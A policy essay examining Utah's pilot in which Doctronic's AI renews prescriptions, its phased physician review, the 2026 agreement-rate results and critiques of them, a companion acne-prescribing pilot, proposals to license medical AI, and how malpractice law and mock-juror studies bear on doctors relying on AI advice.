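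The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or the pill bottle. The program checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illnesses. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants and birth control, but no controlled substances or injections. Each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

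California's AB 1979 prohibits clinics from letting AI do licensed work by itself. Utah has the same kind of licensing law but promised not to enforce parts of it against Doctronic, as long as the company keeps to a contract. That contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its heading. It has three phases:

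- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the program issues renewals by itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement calls for doctors to review prescriptions for the first 250 patients overall, although Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that they would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would have meant at least 2,250 reviews. Counting overall gives little more than one patient per drug on average if each patient renews one. A rarely prescribed but risky drug could reach the second phase without any doctor having checked how the program handles it.

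The agreement also lacks pass marks. It lists first-phase measures, such as how often the program approves a request, how often doctors agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but it doesn't set how often doctors must agree with the program for it to pass. The approval rate is an odd measure, since a program that approved everything would score 100%. The FDA's retinal trial had a stated threshold for failure, whereas Utah officials decide whether the program has passed after seeing its results.

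Doctronic must report every month and pass on any complaint or harm it learns of, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. But the later checks may not reveal a rare problem. If doctors reviewed a random 5% to 10% of renewals, they would have at least a 90% chance of missing any particular dangerous one.

### What the May 2026 results measure

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% overcautious. Overall, the physicians agreed with the program's decision in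 about 85 of every 100 requests, thought it too cautious in about nine and wanted more information in about six.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives a number. The pilot was still in its first phase, so it should have included no more than 250 patients, though there could have been more requests than patients because one patient can renew several drugs. If there were 250 requests, the program would have recommended 180 renewals, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 86% and 94%. With fewer requests, the range would be wider.

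Fierce Healthcare also reports a more favorable figure of 97%, the share of cases in which at least one reviewing physician thought the renewal was appropriate. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had asked for more information, not when the first had approved the renewal, so the extra review could raise the program's score but never lower it.

Even perfect agreement with physicians wouldn't show that patients did well, because the physicians judged the program's decisions from information the program had gathered. Suppose Brendan asks to renew a blood-pressure tablet that has started to make him faint when he stands up. If the program's questions don't cover fainting, the physician reads a record that doesn't mention it and approves the renewal. The renewal then counts as a success in the pilot, even though Brendan later falls down the stairs.

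The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they may have been inclined to accept a recommendation already in front of them. When a physician and the program disagree, the physician isn't always right. In the *Healthcare AI* slides, Utah officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the program as often as they agreed with each other. This is a good sign that the program behaves like an ordinary physician, but ordinary physicians sometimes renew prescriptions with little checking, and the program could match them by doing the same.

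To measure how AI renewal affects patients, researchers could offer it to a random half of those who want it, then compare their missed doses, blood pressure, side effects and hospital admissions with those of the other half. The state promised to track several such outcomes, including safety and whether patients kept taking their medicine, when it announced the pilot in January (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Without a comparison group, though, it will be hard to tell how much of any change is due to the program.

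About three months into the program, the state reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures were due in later phases. The absence of incidents is welcome, but it is weak evidence of safety in a program this small. If 250 patients used the program and none came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 80.

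### The board's request and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that every renewal needs a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions, and that a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The American College of Physicians also objected to AI approving renewals without a physician's review at the time of renewal.

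The board's main reason is accuracy, since its members think physicians will notice things the program misses. But it also called renewals a task "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners", which describes the law the state had suspended and gives no reason to keep it. The claim about accuracy is plausible if the physician reassesses the patient each time, but less so if the physician clears a queue of requests between appointments.

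The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the second phase would begin only after the program had shown consistent safety in the first. It invited the board to look at the data and said the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every decision. That review is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it does not support the later ones, in which the program would issue renewals before any physician had looked at them.

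The board's chair, Alan Smith, had put his worry more bluntly in March, when he said he was afraid that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor who also has a medical degree, told KUER that the pilot might harm patients and still produce data too poor to learn from. If he is right about the data, the pilot will not achieve the state's purpose in allowing it, which is to gather evidence.

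Some of the board's concerns did lead to changes. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed requiring the program to ask patients about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before renewing certain blood thinners, and to refer them to a physician if they answered yes to any question.

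The office also acknowledged in its memorandum that a pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not their kidney test results or what their doctor was worried about. It admitted that this gap matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It still decided against requiring access to full medical records, and recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or to have a free video appointment.

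The office argued that ordinary care often does no better. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on what is on file, and by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. The tracking view would also compare the AI with real practice rather than with an ideal physician. But the office accepted that this comparison has limits, because a pharmacist who knows the patient may notice something that would not show up in a text chat.

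### Mello's critique

Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, thinks the pilot deserves serious analysis. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she accepts that many patients struggle to see a physician and that many long-term prescriptions hardly change. According to Stanford Law School's summary of the article, she objects that there was little evidence about the program before launch, that nobody had planned an independent evaluation, and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. She also points out that an expiring prescription brings patients in to see a physician, who may find another problem.

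Doctronic's main evidence before launch was its own study of 500 urgent-care cases. Its treatment plan matched the physician's in 99.2% of them, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81%. Both figures again measure agreement with physicians, and neither covers renewals. Mello's criticism therefore seems fair, and Doctronic could have tested the system on old renewal requests with known results at little expense.

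The state has since addressed some of the other problems. It published the May results and began an independent review. The May memorandum proposed deleting a clause under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". That clause was strange, because Doctronic had told the public that it carried malpractice insurance for the AI. The memorandum also proposed lifting a cap on damages for renewals in the pilot, set at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The later slides list updated terms among the improvements.

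Lost appointments are harder to deal with. The agreement keeps some of them by limiting how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician. Whether it keeps enough depends on how often these visits reveal something important, which agreement rates on renewals can't measure.

Mello also warns of "scope creep", according to TechTarget, in which a company substantially changes a system after approval without the same scrutiny. Doctronic's founders have told Fierce Healthcare that they could adjust the program to approve more requests and that they hope to add injectable drugs. The adjustment might improve the program, since nearly a third of the referrals seemed overcautious. But the 91% figure applies to the program before the adjustment, and a program that approves more doubtful requests will probably also approve more that it shouldn't. The state's office says it isn't in a hurry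 to make the program less cautious.

### Utah since October 2026

In July, human doctors were still reviewing all of Doctronic's renewals, and the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement runs for 12 months from 24 October 2025, when the last party signed it, and can be extended once by up to 12 months.

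By October the state was expanding the programme. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported new pilots on 5 October, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

One of the new pilots goes beyond renewals and lets an app from Nolla Health issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The app bases them on photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions, and it can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne.

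| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne creams) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each prescription first | 250 patients | 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients |
| Doctor reviews a sample | 5–10%, monthly | Weekly |

Nolla's program requires fewer reviewed patients, even though it makes a decision that no doctor has already made for the patient. The lower number could be reasonable, because the wrong acne cream is usually less dangerous than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. But the app must also recognise when a spot isn't acne, and 100 patients may well include no one with a more serious condition. The company says that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the app's recommendations, but this figure again measures agreement rather than accuracy.

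Both pilots also depend on federal law, which Utah can't suspend. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in the same article whether Nolla's program is a medical device, whether it needs FDA review and whether software may prescribe at all. Doctronic's founders told ABC News that they see their AI as practising medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

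### Licensing software

Utah's approach depends on individual contracts, but some people would prefer a general licence for AI, comparable to a doctor's. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told ABC News that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants common standards for deciding when a program is ready. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI count as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the software.

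A licence would have advantages over a contract with one company, because every developer would face the same test and the state could publish the pass mark in advance. The state could also choose who sets the test. According to ABC News, a board of AI specialists with no doctors oversees the Doctronic pilot. That makes the board less likely to notice a dangerous drug on the list. A board of only doctors would know about drugs, but it would have a conflict of interest because it would be deciding whether to admit a competitor.

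A doctor's licence is a poor model for AI in one way, though. A doctor who was competent last year is probably still competent this year, but a developer can replace a program overnight. A licence for AI would have to cover a particular version and task, and lapse if either changed much. It would also require continuing checks against patients' outcomes. Doctors rarely face such checks, but AI needs them more because a faulty program can harm everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients.

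### How negligence law could move authority

Authority can also shift without any new rule. A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law expects. US courts have usually judged this by what competent doctors customarily do. If most dermatologists start to consult an accurate AI system, a dermatologist who misses a melanoma without consulting it will look careless.

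Courts can occasionally require more of doctors than customary practice does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost some of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for it, but Washington's Supreme Court held her doctors negligent for not testing her, because the test was cheap and harmless. Few courts have followed that decision, but a lawyer could still make the same argument against doctors who don't use an AI system that costs a few dollars and catches more cancers.

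*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use machine diagnosis if it becomes clearly superior. At first, doctors and machines may do best together, because they make different mistakes. But as the machines improve, doctors will face growing legal and ethical pressure to leave diagnosis to them.

Froomkin and colleagues think the law should resist this last step, mostly for the sake of long-run accuracy. If machines make nearly all diagnoses, developers will have mainly machine diagnoses to train new systems on. Doctors will find these hard to audit, and the quality of diagnosis could fall without anybody noticing. Froomkin and colleagues would therefore change the standard of care so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

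This is a serious worry for illnesses in which the diagnosis is the only record of what was wrong. It is weaker for moles, because a biopsy can check the diagnosis independently of the machine, provided that somebody also biopsies a few of the moles it classifies as harmless. Requiring doctors to take part in every case is an expensive way to get independent data, since blind checks on a random sample would also provide some. Froomkin and colleagues have a good argument against removing doctors completely, but it doesn't show that every patient needs one.

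Their prediction also combines a duty to consult a system with a duty to obey it, and a court could impose the first on the dermatologist without the second. To establish a duty to obey, a patient would need to show that a competent doctor would have followed the system in that case. Berz's conditions about approval, endorsement and information would be a sensible minimum for that duty.

Current law may discourage doctors from relying on an AI system even when evidence shows it is accurate. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that doctors are safest legally if they follow the usual standard of care and use AI to confirm it. A doctor who follows good but unusual advice from a system takes a legal risk that she could avoid by ignoring it. Authority would then follow the evidence only after the usual standard of care had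 changed, which can take many years.

### What mock jurors decide

Juries decide many of these cases when they reach trial, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which 2,000 US adults each read one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

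When the AI advised standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it advised something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. So doctors may have less to fear from following unusual AI advice than Price, Gerke and Cohen supposed. Participants seem to have given some weight to both standard practice and the AI's advice.

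In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient if there was no AI, 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% if the AI had found it. The pattern for lung cancer was similar. The small difference between no AI and an AI that missed the problem could easily be due to chance, so agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist no clear protection, but disagreeing with it made participants more likely to side with the patient.

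The participants read short summaries alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, and most claims never reach a jury. But when lawyers settle claims, they try to predict what a jury would decide, so even a rough idea of how jurors react can affect what doctors do.

A jury judging a radiologist in hindsight sees the one warning she wrongly dismissed, but not the hundreds she was right to dismiss. In the brain-bleed case, participants were less harsh when they learned how often the AI's warnings were false. To judge a doctor fairly, a court would need that figure and a record of her disagreements with the system, which few hospitals keep.

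These reactions give the dermatologist a further reason to remove every disputed mole. If the system labels a mole cancerous and she leaves it alone, the patient's lawyers will use the warning as key evidence against her in any lawsuit. Fear of a jury therefore leads her to follow the more alarming judgment, whether hers or the system's, rather than the more accurate one. That may be roughly the right policy for moles, but for prostate biopsies it would harm many men in order to protect their doctors from lawsuits.
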